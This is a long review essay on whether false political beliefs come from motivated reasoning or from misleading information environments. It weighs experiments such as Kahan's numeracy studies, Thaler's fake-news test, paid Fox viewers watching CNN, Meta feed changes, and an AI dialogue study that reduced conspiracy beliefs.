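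Kahan and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 American adults about climate change. Overall, people who knew more science and were better with numbers were very slightly less worried about it. They should have been more worried if people dismissed the risk because they didn't understand the science. Among people with egalitarian and communal values, those who knew more were a little more concerned, while among people who favoured hierarchy and individualism they were less concerned, so the two groups were furthest apart among the people who knew most.

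In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2017) asked 1,111 Americans to interpret a small table of results. One version described a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to work, because 223 is by far the largest number. But 84 per cent of the patients who went without it got better, compared with 75 per cent of those who used it. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime fell in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns. (The researchers also swapped the column headings for some people, so that the cream or the ban did work.)

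People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question whatever the right answer was. On the gun ban question, they were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when it didn't. Among people who were less good with numbers, the difference was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people use their skill to defend their side.

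Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find this pattern in a preregistered replication, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. These results count against the claim that skill makes the bias worse, but they don't show that people treat welcome and unwelcome answers alike.

### How much prior beliefs can explain

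Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that results like these fit two explanations equally well. A person may reject a report because she wants to keep her belief, which is motivated reasoning, or because she wants the truth and doesn't find the source credible. They argue that studies of climate opinion have mostly failed to distinguish the two, not that motivated reasoning is rare. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticize the standard experimental designs on similar grounds. Researchers can randomly assign what people read but not which party they support, and supporters of different parties already held different beliefs before the experiment.

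Suppose Jack is 80 per cent sure that the death penalty deters murder. He thinks half of all studies are sound, and that a sound study gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time and an unsound one 50 per cent of the time. If he reads a study that finds a deterrent effect, by Bayes' rule he should be 58 per cent sure that it is sound. If the study finds no effect, he should be only 39 per cent sure. Jack should therefore rate the study that agrees with him more highly, as the students did, even if he has no wish to be right.

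Druckman and McGrath's stricter standard is that someone aiming at accuracy will judge evidence independently of what she already believed about the question. Jack doesn't meet that standard, even though he has followed Bayes' rule exactly. So the students' ratings are weaker evidence of bias than even Druckman and McGrath's argument implies.

But after reading one study on each side, Jack should still be 80 per cent sure that the death penalty deters murder, because the two studies cancel out. His low opinion of the unwelcome study came from his belief about the death penalty, so he can't use that opinion to strengthen the belief. The students' polarization therefore needs a special explanation, even though their ratings of the studies don't.

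*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* shows that mixed evidence can strengthen opposite beliefs in people who follow Bayes' rule only if they have different theories of how untrustworthy studies go wrong. Suppose Jack thinks that most criminologists dislike the death penalty, so that an unsound study finds against it 80 per cent of the time. Kate, who opposes the death penalty, thinks that unsound studies find in favour of it 80 per cent of the time. They still agree about sound studies, and they agree that half of all studies are sound.

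| | Jack | Kate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that it deters murder, before reading | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance that a study finds an effect, if there is one | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Chance that a study finds an effect, if there is none | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Chance of one study finding an effect and the next not, if there is one | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Chance of the same two results, if there is none | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Belief that it deters murder, after reading | 0.86 | 0.14 |

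Jack and Kate have read the same two studies and moved further apart without breaking any rule. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) explains more generally when this can happen. If two people agree about how likely each piece of evidence is when a claim is true and when it is false, the same evidence can't push them in opposite directions. It can if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, such as the researchers' honesty.

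People can even reasonably move away from the view a message argues for. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment by Zhou in which Republicans read one of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change. None increased their support, and three reduced it. If readers thought a message was aimed at people whose interests conflicted with their own, they could sensibly infer that the policy would be bad for them.

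The environmentalist can say that Jack learned his theory of bad research from people he trusts. The same might be true of the students, but a researcher would have to check. She could ask people beforehand which way they think bad studies tend to lean, then see whether only those who think they lean one way become more extreme. If people who thought bad studies leaned neither way also became more extreme, this explanation would fail.

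Prior beliefs can also explain the results of Kahan's survey. People who know more about science have probably also heard more about the dispute over climate science, including their own side's reasons for distrusting the scientists. Druckman and McGrath make this point about an experiment in which Bolsen and Druckman told people that scientists agree about human-caused warming. The message increased belief in human-caused warming among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little, but not among Republicans who knew a lot. The more knowledgeable Republicans may have been defending their beliefs, or they may have had less confidence in climate scientists.

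Prior belief alone could also explain the responses to the gun-ban table, although this case looks harder because the participants only had to say what the numbers showed. People tend to check a calculation when the answer surprises them, as when a restaurant bill seems too high. Someone who believes that gun bans reduce crime will accept a first impression that this one did, and look again if it seems to have failed. Only people with some skill can benefit from the second look, so this habit would produce the original pattern. It would not excuse anyone for giving the wrong answer.

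In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared people's final political beliefs with those an unbiased Bayesian would have reached. More analytic thinkers' beliefs were closer to the Bayesian ones, and the study found little evidence that analytic thinking magnified political bias. Pennycook and Rand's work on fake news supported similar conclusions.

### Is selective scrutiny rational?

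Jack may also spend longer looking for flaws in the unwelcome study. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that this can be a sensible way to pursue the truth. Jack thinks the unwelcome study has a 61 per cent chance of being unsound, compared with 42 per cent for the welcome one. If he has time to examine only one closely, he is more likely to find a flaw in the unwelcome one.

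This explains where Jack looks, but not yet why looking should make him more extreme. Suppose he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the study is flawed, and that he would find a flaw half the time if there were one. He then has a 30 per cent chance of finding a flaw, in which case he can be certain that the study is flawed. If he finds nothing, his belief that it is flawed should fall to 43 per cent. On average, his belief after the search will be 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.43, or 60 per cent, the same as before he looked.

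Dorst answers that finding nothing is ambiguous. A person who finds a flaw knows what she has found, but one who doesn't may be unsure whether the study was good or she missed something she should have seen. He compares this to trying to complete a word with missing letters. If you can complete it, you know there is a word there, but if you can't, you may wonder whether there is one. Dorst argues that such a person can reasonably respond less to finding nothing than an ideal Bayesian would. If Jack lowers his belief only to 55 per cent when he finds nothing, his average belief after the search rises to about 69 per cent. Repeatedly searching unwelcome studies for flaws would then move him steadily towards his own side.

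Dorst reaches this result by dropping the usual Bayesian assumption that a rational person can always tell how confident her evidence entitles her to be. He may be right to drop it, since people are often unsure how well they have searched. But Jack can also predict the drift. If he knows that he examines only unwelcome studies closely, he knows that he will find flaws mostly on one side, and he could allow for that. Dorst's argument would help Levy only if rationality doesn't require this correction, and the ordinary Bayesian standard does require it.

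### A test that allows for distrust

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment in which prior beliefs should make no difference. It works like this:

1. Participants answer a factual question with a number. One question gave the American murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million, and asked for the rate in 2016. (It was 53.) Participants give the figure that they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below, which is called their median.
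2. A computer picks one of two sources at random. True News always tells the truth and Fake News never does.
3. The source tells the participant that the answer is higher than her guess, or that it is lower.
4. Without knowing which source sent the message, she says how likely it is that it came from True News. Accurate guesses and ratings improve her chance of winning ten dollars.

A Bayesian should give the same rating to either message. She has just indicated that the answer is equally likely to be higher or lower than her guess, so True News and Fake News were each equally likely to send either message, and the message gives her no evidence about which source sent it. She should keep whatever probability she first gave to True News, whether that was 50 per cent or, if she is more trusting, 70. Neither a strong opinion about crime nor a general distrust of news should make her rate one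 message above the other.

Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 and analysed the answers of 897 Americans who preferred one party to the other. On nine political topics, they rated messages that suited their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics, including climate change, and was larger among stronger partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler got similar results from new participants a year later.

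The average ratings were about 62 per cent for welcome messages and 53 per cent for unwelcome ones. Suppose that Leo, a Republican, gives these ratings on the murder question, where a higher figure suits his party. If the message says "higher", he must think there is a 62 per cent chance that the true figure is higher than his guess. If it says "lower", he must think there is a 47 per cent chance that the true figure is higher. He should have expected each message half the time, so on average he ends up 54.5 per cent sure that the figure is higher. But he began at 50 per cent, and the messages gave him no reason to expect his belief to rise.

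No amount of suspicion towards the source explains this if Leo understood the rules and his guess was his median, but neither condition is certain. If he actually thought, when he gave his guess, that there was a 54.5 per cent chance of a higher figure, Bayes' rule would produce almost the whole gap. This could happen if he guessed hastily, stayed too close to the 54 in the question, and had second thoughts on the next screen. Thaler replies that people spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages, 14.6 and 14.8 seconds on average. But the times should also be the same if people have second thoughts whichever message they see.

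Leo may also have suspected that Fake News was biased against his party. If he thought it would send the unwelcome message 59 per cent of the time, regardless of the truth, that alone would produce a gap of about nine points. The instructions ruled this out, but in 2018 many Americans understood "fake news" differently. Thaler points out that people with this suspicion should revise their guesses more after welcome messages than their ratings alone would explain. He found no significant difference, though he accepts that some participants may have had this suspicion.

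So a fairly small bias in the guesses could explain the result without motivated reasoning. Still, the tilt appeared across very different subjects, grew with partisanship and held up in most of Thaler's checks. Motivated reasoning seems the most likely explanation for at least part of it.

The size of the tilt also matters. Moving from 50 to 54.5 per cent is like receiving evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.2. It would take about twelve such steps to go from 50 to 90 per cent. That might not take long if the tilt operates every time someone reads the news, but the experiment doesn't show whether the effect accumulates.

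### Changing what people want to believe

A more direct test would change people's motives and leave everything else the same. Merola says in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now agree a successful test must do this. Druckman and McGrath describe an early attempt by Bolsen and colleagues, who asked people about a real American energy law. People supported the law if they read that their own party endorsed it, and opposed it if they read that the other party did. The endorsements had no effect on people who knew they would have to justify their view of the law. This shows that people can set party cues aside when they expect to give reasons, but not that they had been protecting their party, since someone with little interest in energy policy might sensibly follow her party until she had to think about it.

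Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, varied when the motive appeared. A Bayesian ends up with the same belief whatever order the evidence comes in, but a motive can distort only how people read what comes after it. If people want their party to be right, learning its position before they read the arguments should bias how they read them, and learning it afterwards should not have the same effect.

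In their first experiment, 1,500 Americans considered six real ballot proposals. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could show genuine endorsements from either side without deceiving anyone. Each participant also read a reason for or against the proposal. Endorsements from their own party rather than the other party made people about 12 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a proposal. A favourable reason rather than an unfavourable one made a difference of only about 5 points. People also found reasons more persuasive when they agreed with them, but learning about the endorsements before rather than after the reasons made no detectable difference. The estimate was slightly opposite to the direction expected from motivated reasoning, and any effect in the expected direction was probably no more than about one point.

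This is good evidence for Levy's account of deference. People relied on their party far more than on the arguments, apparently without misreading the arguments to suit their party. Some caution is necessary because few people had strong feelings about these proposals. Little and Nunnari reply that they needed neutral proposals to vary the endorsements, and that people would already know where the parties stood on a subject like abortion.

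In the second experiment, another 1,500 people had to write an argument for or against each of three proposals and could earn a bonus for being persuasive. The researchers assigned the sides at random and gave no information about parties. People assigned to argue for a proposal ended up about 7 points more likely to support it than those assigned to argue against it when they learned their side after reading the evidence, and about 12 points more likely when they learned it before. The extra 5 points are hard to explain as reasonable distrust, since a randomly assigned side is not evidence about the proposal and everyone eventually learned the same things.

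Why this happened is less clear. People who knew their side in advance were not significantly better at remembering evidence that supported it. But they began to favour their side while still reading, and were more likely to use supportive evidence in their arguments. Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters, because they spend more of their time arguing. Their experiments didn't study politicians or activists, but if the suggestion is right, it complicates the environmentalist explanation, because voters might reason well from the testimony of party leaders whose own beliefs came from motivated reasoning.

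Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, used a financial motive instead of a political one. Participants saw a coloured ball and judged whether it came from urn X or urn Y. The urns were in one of two carts with different mixtures of balls, and participants didn't know which cart the computer had chosen. A colour that pointed to X in one cart could therefore point to Y in the other. In some rounds, participants earned more if the urn was X, so they had a reason to hope it was.

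In this situation, a Bayesian considers both carts and gives more weight to the one that makes the colour more likely. Other people choose the cart that fits best and ignore the other. The second method is more vulnerable to wishful thinking. Suppose that purple balls are distributed like this:

| | First cart | Second cart |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purple balls in urn X | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Share of purple balls in urn Y | 0.30 | 0.80 |
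| Overall chance of purple | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Chance of urn X after seeing purple | 0.70 | 0.27 |

A Bayesian who sees a purple ball should think there is a 48 per cent chance of urn X. Someone who chooses the better-fitting cart will say 27 per cent. But if hoping for X makes the first cart seem slightly more plausible, she will switch to it and say 70 per cent.

More than 60 per cent of Qiao's participants behaved roughly like Bayesians, and about 17 per cent chose the best-fitting cart. The prospect of extra money raised belief in the preferred urn by only 0.5 points among the rough Bayesians, 8.4 points among those who chose the best-fitting cart, and 1.7 points on average across all participants.

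Ann's case resembles choosing between carts, because what the scientists' warning means depends on whether they are honest or campaigning. Qiao's result suggests that a wish could affect which of these she believes. She might then seem to be reasoning well from a theory about her sources that she had chosen partly because she liked the conclusion it led to. But most participants were hardly affected, and hoping to win a few dollars is quite unlike her loyalty to a party.

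Qiao also describes an experiment by Bolte and Fan (2024), who gave people identical reports about their performance on a test. People thought flattering reports were more likely to be independent of each other than unflattering ones. Ann might similarly be too quick to count several neighbours as separate witnesses when she likes what they say. In the experiment, however, this tendency did not significantly bias what people finally believed about their performance.

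### Could the environmentalist explanation be refuted?

Levy's defenders can answer many of these experiments by saying that the participants distrusted what they heard. If defenders could always give this answer, no experiment could count against the claim that people reason well.

How much the defence can explain depends on what people may reasonably believe about a source. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* cites a result by Shmaya and Yariv (2016) showing that Bayes' rule excludes little if there are no limits on those beliefs. Suppose someone starts at 50 per cent and would move to 55 after good news and to 20 after bad news. Some belief about the source will make this consistent with Bayes' rule. But if she would move to 60 after good news and to 55 after bad news, no belief about the source will make it consistent. She would have known in advance that her estimate was going to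 rise, so she should have raised it already.

To show that a person is reasoning badly in this way, researchers need to know how she would have responded to messages she didn't receive. Thaler's experiment could detect a drift because it compared many people's reactions to both messages.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* sets tighter limits. A person who partly trusts a source must keep the same initial trust in it, and the same alternative theory of how it produces reports, however the source describes itself. If she changed these to suit each description, someone could offer her a series of trades that she would accept but that together were certain to lose her money.

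This makes incomplete trust testable. A person who fully trusts a source should consider only how many times likelier a message is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a source says it would issue a certain warning 60 per cent of the time if there were a danger and 20 per cent of the time if there were none. Someone who trusts the source completely and is 50 per cent confident that there is a danger should become 75 per cent confident when she hears the warning. She should also become 75 per cent confident if the source gives the figures as 6 and 2 per cent instead.

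Suppose she trusts the source only halfway, and thinks it may instead issue the warning 40 per cent of the time regardless of the facts. She should move to 63 per cent in the first case, but only to 52 in the second. A very rare warning makes her suspect that the source isn't working as described. The paper reports an experiment by Saeed (2026) in which people responded less, on average, when a message was rarer. It also reports that in an experiment by Hu (2026), 95 per cent of participants behaved as though they weren't completely sure how their information arose. Incomplete trust seems to be common even when nothing political is at stake, so researchers should hesitate to call every departure from the textbook answer a bias.

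The theory also rules out some behaviour. For example, a person who overreacts to a source's surprising messages no matter how the source describes itself is not following the theory. Trust can fall after an unwelcome message, but it should fall only as far as the person's earlier beliefs require. Jack thought half of all studies were sound, and an unwelcome result should have lowered his trust in the study from 50 to 39 per cent. A researcher could describe a study's methods to him, ask how much he trusted it, and only then reveal its result. If his trust fell to 15 per cent, his earlier distrust would not explain the drop.

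None of these tests would detect bias in a person whose wishes had shaped her beliefs before the experiment started, because she could still respond perfectly to everything the researchers told her. Little and Nunnari accept that such a bias is nearly impossible to detect. They think it matters less in the long run, because people with different motives should eventually agree if they keep receiving the same evidence. That is true if they interpret the evidence in the same way, but someone with Ann's view of scientists would hardly change her mind after hearing many more reports.

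Levy's claim is also about most bad beliefs, so finding some motivated reasoning doesn't refute it. The question is how much of the disagreement between groups comes from motives and how much from what people have heard. Thaler's experiment gives a rough indication. How far people's ratings tilted towards one party accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in how far their initial guesses favoured it, compared with 7 per cent for age, education, religion and other non-political characteristics combined. The true figure may well be higher, because he had only a few ratings from each person and so measured the tilt imprecisely. But if people's guesses shaped their ratings, rather than the reverse, 13 per cent would overstate the influence of motives.

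## Do beliefs change when the information changes?

If misleading information is the main cause of bad beliefs, false beliefs should be most common among the people who see the most of it, and people should change their minds when they start getting better information. Researchers have tested both predictions, but they measure beliefs by asking questions, so it matters whether people believe the answers they give.

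### How many false beliefs are sincere?

In January 2017 Donald Trump's press secretary said that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs showed a much smaller crowd than at Barack Obama's in 2009. Within days, Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, surveyed 1,388 American adults about a photograph of each crowd. They asked half which picture came from which inauguration, and the other half only which picture had more people.

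| | Matched the pictures wrongly | Said the smaller crowd had more people |
|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | 41% | 15% |
| Clinton voters | 8% | 2% |
| Non-voters | 21% | 3% |

Someone who had never seen the pictures could get the first question wrong by sincerely guessing in Trump's favour, but anyone who could see them could answer the second. If the 2 or 3 per cent of other people who got the second question wrong were careless or joking, about 12 in every 100 Trump voters gave an answer they could see was false, presumably to support him. In *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, Ross and Levy (2023) found a weaker version of the same pattern more than two years later. Levy notes that better-educated Republicans were more likely to choose the wrong picture, which makes sense if they recognized it and knew what the argument was about.

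Most false beliefs are harder to rule out, so researchers more often pay people for correct answers and see whether Democrats' and Republicans' answers move closer together. Across 44 American studies that used payment or another way of discouraging insincere answers, the gap between the parties shrank by about a quarter on average. Payment alone shrank it by about a third. Some of that reduction may not reflect insincerity, because people also think harder or look up the answer when they are paid to be correct.

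Paying people for correct answers is a poor way to test whether they believe a conspiracy theory. A person who thinks the election was stolen may expect the researchers to disagree, and so give the answer she thinks they will pay for. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) avoided this problem by letting people bet on future events. In November 2020 Trump's allies were predicting that proof of fraud would soon overturn the result, and in July 2021 that it would put him back in office. Someone who repeats such a prediction only to show support should be reluctant to bet on it. Graham and Yair estimated that about 80 per cent of the Republicans who made the first prediction were sincere, and more than 90 per cent of those who made the second.

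The researchers also tried other methods, in four surveys with 13,897 responses. One was a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. If people agree with 2.0 statements on average, and others who see the same list plus the claim about fraud agree with 2.4, then about 40 per cent believe the claim, and nobody has had to admit it. They also asked people directly to be honest, and gave them other questions where they could vent related feelings. None of these methods had a statistically significant effect. Among Republicans, no estimate was larger than two percentage points, and three of the five were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

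Newer evidence on the economy is similar. After Trump returned to office in 2025, Republicans became much more cheerful about the economy and Democrats much gloomier. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which Graham asked more than 2,800 adults to predict official statistics before they were published. Without payment, the gap between the parties was 0.44 standard deviations. When people were offered two dollars for a correct answer, the gap was 0.38, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though they spent longer on the questions.

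Levy's other explanation for the odder answers is that people are playing. Conspiracy theories are fun, as their popularity in films suggests, and an adult absorbed in one can forget that she is pretending. A child playing doctor with a stuffed giraffe soon notices that it isn't a patient, but nothing in daily life contradicts a story about secret plotters who cover their tracks. Levy thinks many people treat "Stolen Election" this way. Graham and Yair's bets suggest that most people who endorsed the claim weren't pretending, although only about half of those who endorsed it were confident it was true and the rest thought it probably was.

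Levy says in his account of play that genuine beliefs guide behaviour and respond to evidence, and that a person who reports a belief without these properties doesn't really hold it, even if she thinks she does. If someone refuses to give up a theory whatever she hears, Levy can say that she was only playing. His account therefore risks making it true by definition that believers respond to evidence, in which case no experiment could show otherwise.

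So insincerity makes the problem smaller, but mostly for the strangest beliefs. It explains very little of the professed belief that the election was stolen. Levy himself acknowledges that many people who call climate change a hoax may not mean it, but that they plainly don't accept what climate scientists say.

### How much misinformation do people see?

Studies of what people read and watch have found less fake news than public alarm would suggest. In 2020 Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated that fake news made up 0.15 per cent of Americans' daily media diet and news of all kinds at most about 14 per cent, which would make fake news roughly one hundredth of the news. Exposure is also very uneven. Grinberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that 1 per cent of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to fake news sources during the 2016 election.

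Williams told Nautilus that the panic about misinformation is misguided. The few people who consume a lot of it, he said, tend to be extremely partisan or dogmatic already, so misinformation probably didn't make them that way. This fits his theory that people look for stories that support what they want to believe. It also fits Levy's, since a person who distrusts the mainstream press would look for news elsewhere. But the small audience for misinformation does rule out fake news websites as the source of the most common false beliefs. Far more people believe that fraud decided the 2020 election than can have read much about it on such sites, though they could have heard it from the president.

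Counts of fake news also leave out accurate stories that mislead. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes a study in which Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured how both kinds affected people's willingness to be vaccinated against Covid. They showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and tested whether each one changed their intention to get vaccinated. The headlines that lowered it were those suggesting that the vaccine was bad for people's health. The researchers then used ratings from other participants and a language-processing model to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of the vaccination campaign. They multiplied each prediction by the number of people who had seen the link.

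The links had 2.7 billion views. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false received 0.3 per cent of them, or about 8 million, and websites with low credibility ratings received 5.1 per cent. Flagged stories reduced vaccination intentions more per view, but unflagged stories casting doubt on the vaccine had so many more views that their total effect was 46 times as large. The most viewed link was an article from a respected news organization whose headline suggested that a doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined.

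According to the article itself, the cause of death was uncertain, and the headline could mislead readers even though it was true. If 9 in every 1,000 people die each year, about 3,500 of every 10 million vaccinated people will die within two weeks of vaccination for unrelated reasons, and newspapers could print a true headline about any of them.

The figure of 46 depends on some large assumptions. Allen, Watts and Rand measured what people said they intended to do just after reading a headline, and had to assume that the effects would add up across millions of people scrolling past at home. Their exploratory calculation that as many as 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated without this content also depends on intentions becoming actions. Even if these assumptions are quite inaccurate, a difference that large is unlikely to disappear. In Penn Today's *How unflagged, factual content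 drives vaccine hesitancy* (2024), Watts says that research on false information has almost entirely neglected information that is "merely biased". Williams largely agrees. He told Hear This Idea that fake news is rare and has little impact compared with other misleading content.

The scarcity of fake news need not weaken the environmentalist explanation, because pollution in Levy's sense is damage to the signs of reliability, not a flood of lies. A single misleading headline from a newspaper that deserves its good reputation may do more of this damage than a thousand posts from an unknown site. The headline's readers trusted a source they had good reason to trust. They could also have clicked through to the article, so a failure to stop and think may partly explain this case too. Counts of web links also leave out what Ann's friends tell her and what she hears from the commentator she admires.

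Still, this defence means Levy needs a measure of pollution other than the number of false stories. A researcher could sample sources, record which have credentials, respectable formats and confident experts, and then check how well these signs predict accuracy. If the signs predicted accuracy about as well as they did 40 years ago, Levy would have to explain why bad beliefs had become more common, or argue that they hadn't.

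### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the causal claim more directly by changing what people watched. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN. According to CJR (2022), 92 per cent of participants called themselves Republicans, and participants reported watching an average of about 14 hours of Fox a week.

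All of them had said they would watch CNN for money. Broockman and Kalla then chose some at random and paid them $15 an hour to do so for four weeks in September 2020. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that the 304 people in the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, while 459 others carried on as usual. To be paid, people had to pass quizzes on the programmes, and they got an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions right. On average, they watched about 23 hours in all and earned roughly $350.

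CNN said much more than Fox about Covid and the integrity of the election, while Fox concentrated on race and protests. Broockman and Kalla explained in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that the paid viewers learned what CNN covered and missed what Fox covered. These viewers became less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, or that Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against Covid at its rallies. They also rated Trump about 3 points lower on a warmth scale, but were no less likely to vote for him.

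Broockman and Kalla (2025) had half expected these viewers to resist everything CNN told them, as some theories of motivated reasoning predict. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, they present the results as evidence against such theories. The results fit the environmentalist explanation better, because these people's factual beliefs changed with the information while their friends, party and personalities stayed the same for the month.

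Levy's account of trust fits the results less well, because the viewers disliked CNN and the experiment did nothing to improve their opinion of it. His account might lead us to expect them to give its reports as little weight as Ann gave the scientists' warning. Perhaps they could believe some of what they saw, such as film of a crowded rally, without much trust in the broadcaster. Gadsby could point out that they also heard the same things repeatedly.

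Their trust in Fox did fall. The paid group disagreed more with the statement that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad, by 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move a typical viewer past about 8 per cent of the others. That could affect beliefs on many subjects. Suppose a viewer sees an even chance that Trump has mishandled something, and an 80 per cent chance that Fox would report it if he had. If Fox says nothing, her belief should fall to 17 per cent. If she sees only a 50 per cent chance that Fox would report it, her belief should fall only to 33 per cent. Trusting Fox less can therefore change her conclusion about Trump even if she believes nothing new from CNN about him.

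The effects had faded after two months, as *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* (Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025) notes in describing the experiment. Broockman told The College Fix that participants went back to Fox, and to their old beliefs, once the payments stopped. Williams would predict this, because he sees people as customers who return to the supplier that sells what they want. But the environmentalist would also expect old beliefs to return with the old information. The environmentalist still has to explain why the viewers went back to Fox, and Levy can say only that they still distrusted CNN and still thought Fox was on their side, despite having just learned that Fox kept things from them.

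Some of that distrust comes from inexperience. In *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, Peterson and Kagalwala found that Americans are hostile to the other side's news sources but rarely encounter them. They argue that people judge these sources by inaccurate stereotypes, which exposure can correct. This is close to Levy's diagnosis of false beliefs about who is reliable. But exposure doesn't always work. In *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* (2022), a week of news from the other side softened Democrats' view that Fox was unfair, but not Republicans' view of MSNBC.

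### A longer experiment in Türkiye

Bowles and colleagues ran a much longer version between 2021 and 2022. They recruited 4,720 people in Türkiye through advertisements and assigned most of those in the main comparison either to a control group or to a news outlet from the opposite political camp. For seven months, people assigned to an outlet followed it on social media, received its headlines weekly on an app, and could win rewards in monthly quizzes about its stories.

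Government supporters who received opposition news became 6 percentage points less likely to say they would vote for the ruling party, but no more likely to say they would vote for the opposition. Opponents of the government who received pro-government news became 5 points more likely to say they would vote for the ruling party. Both groups came to trust the outlets they had been reading. A year after the rewards ended, participants were still reading more of the other side's news, though only the pro-government outlets still affected attitudes to the parties.

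Some people kept reading the other side's news without being paid, which is hard to reconcile with the view that audiences mainly want their own opinions confirmed. In Türkiye, at least, part of the demand for one-sided news seems to have been habit. Bowles and colleagues also found that people came to see the pro-government outlets as more varied, informative and entertaining than they had thought.

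The environmentalist explanation predicts that people will follow their information even when it comes from media under heavy government influence, and here they did. But Bowles and colleagues mostly measured political attitudes and voting intentions, on which there is often no expert view to contradict. They show that information changes people's minds, which is only part of what Levy needs to explain bad beliefs.

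Both experiments also relied on volunteers. People who would not watch CNN for $15 an hour were not in Broockman and Kalla's study, and they may be the people Williams's theory describes best.

### Changing the feed

During the 2020 American election, academic researchers worked with Meta on experiments that changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users over roughly three months. The users saw more from the other side, but the change had no measurable effect on how extreme their opinions were, how they felt about the other party, or whether they believed false claims.

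Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranking of posts with chronological order on both platforms. Users then saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, again with no significant change in polarization or political knowledge over three months. In a further experiment on Facebook, the researchers removed reshared posts from users' feeds. These users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They knew less about the news as a result, but their political opinions hardly changed.

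These results look worse for the environmentalist than the Fox experiment does. Williams would have predicted them, since the users' reasons for holding their opinions had not changed. The environmentalist's best answer is that the researchers changed very little of the users' information. If a person gets a tenth of her political information from Facebook, and a third of the like-minded part of it disappears, then at most about 3 per cent of her information has changed, during an election that everyone around her is talking about. Broockman and Kalla's viewers got nearly six hours a week of coverage they had hardly ever seen before. This answer is reasonable, but it means that finding no effect on one platform can never be strong evidence against the explanation.

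There is also some evidence that people still find the content they want after some of it is removed. In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) studied what happened when Facebook began to remove vaccine misinformation during the pandemic. Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content, but they found no fall in overall engagement with such content, which is easier to explain by people's demand for it than by its supply.

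According to Bowles and colleagues, Bail and colleagues (2018) had people receive news from the other side through a Twitter account for a month. Democrats didn't change, but Republicans became more polarized. Suspicion of the senders could explain that, but no theory predicted that it would happen on Twitter and not with CNN.

### Arguing with an AI model

The largest changes in false belief come from experiments that gave people arguments against a theory they had chosen themselves. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The experiment went like this:

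1. A participant describes a conspiracy theory that she finds convincing, and explains what convinced her.
2. An AI model sums up her belief in a single statement, and she says how confident she is of it, from 0 to 100.
3. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, discusses the theory with her over several turns and answers the particular evidence she gave.
4. She rates the same statement again.

Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was as strong two months later. A fact-check of a sample of the model's arguments found that 99 per cent were true, according to Science Media Centre.

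A fall of 20 per cent would take someone from 80 to 64 per cent confidence, so she would still think the theory more likely true than false. Her odds would fall from 4:1 to about 1.8:1, so all the arguments together would have cut them by a factor of a little over 2. That is a modest effect for a well-informed case against a theory that is usually baseless, but large compared with most earlier attempts to correct such beliefs.

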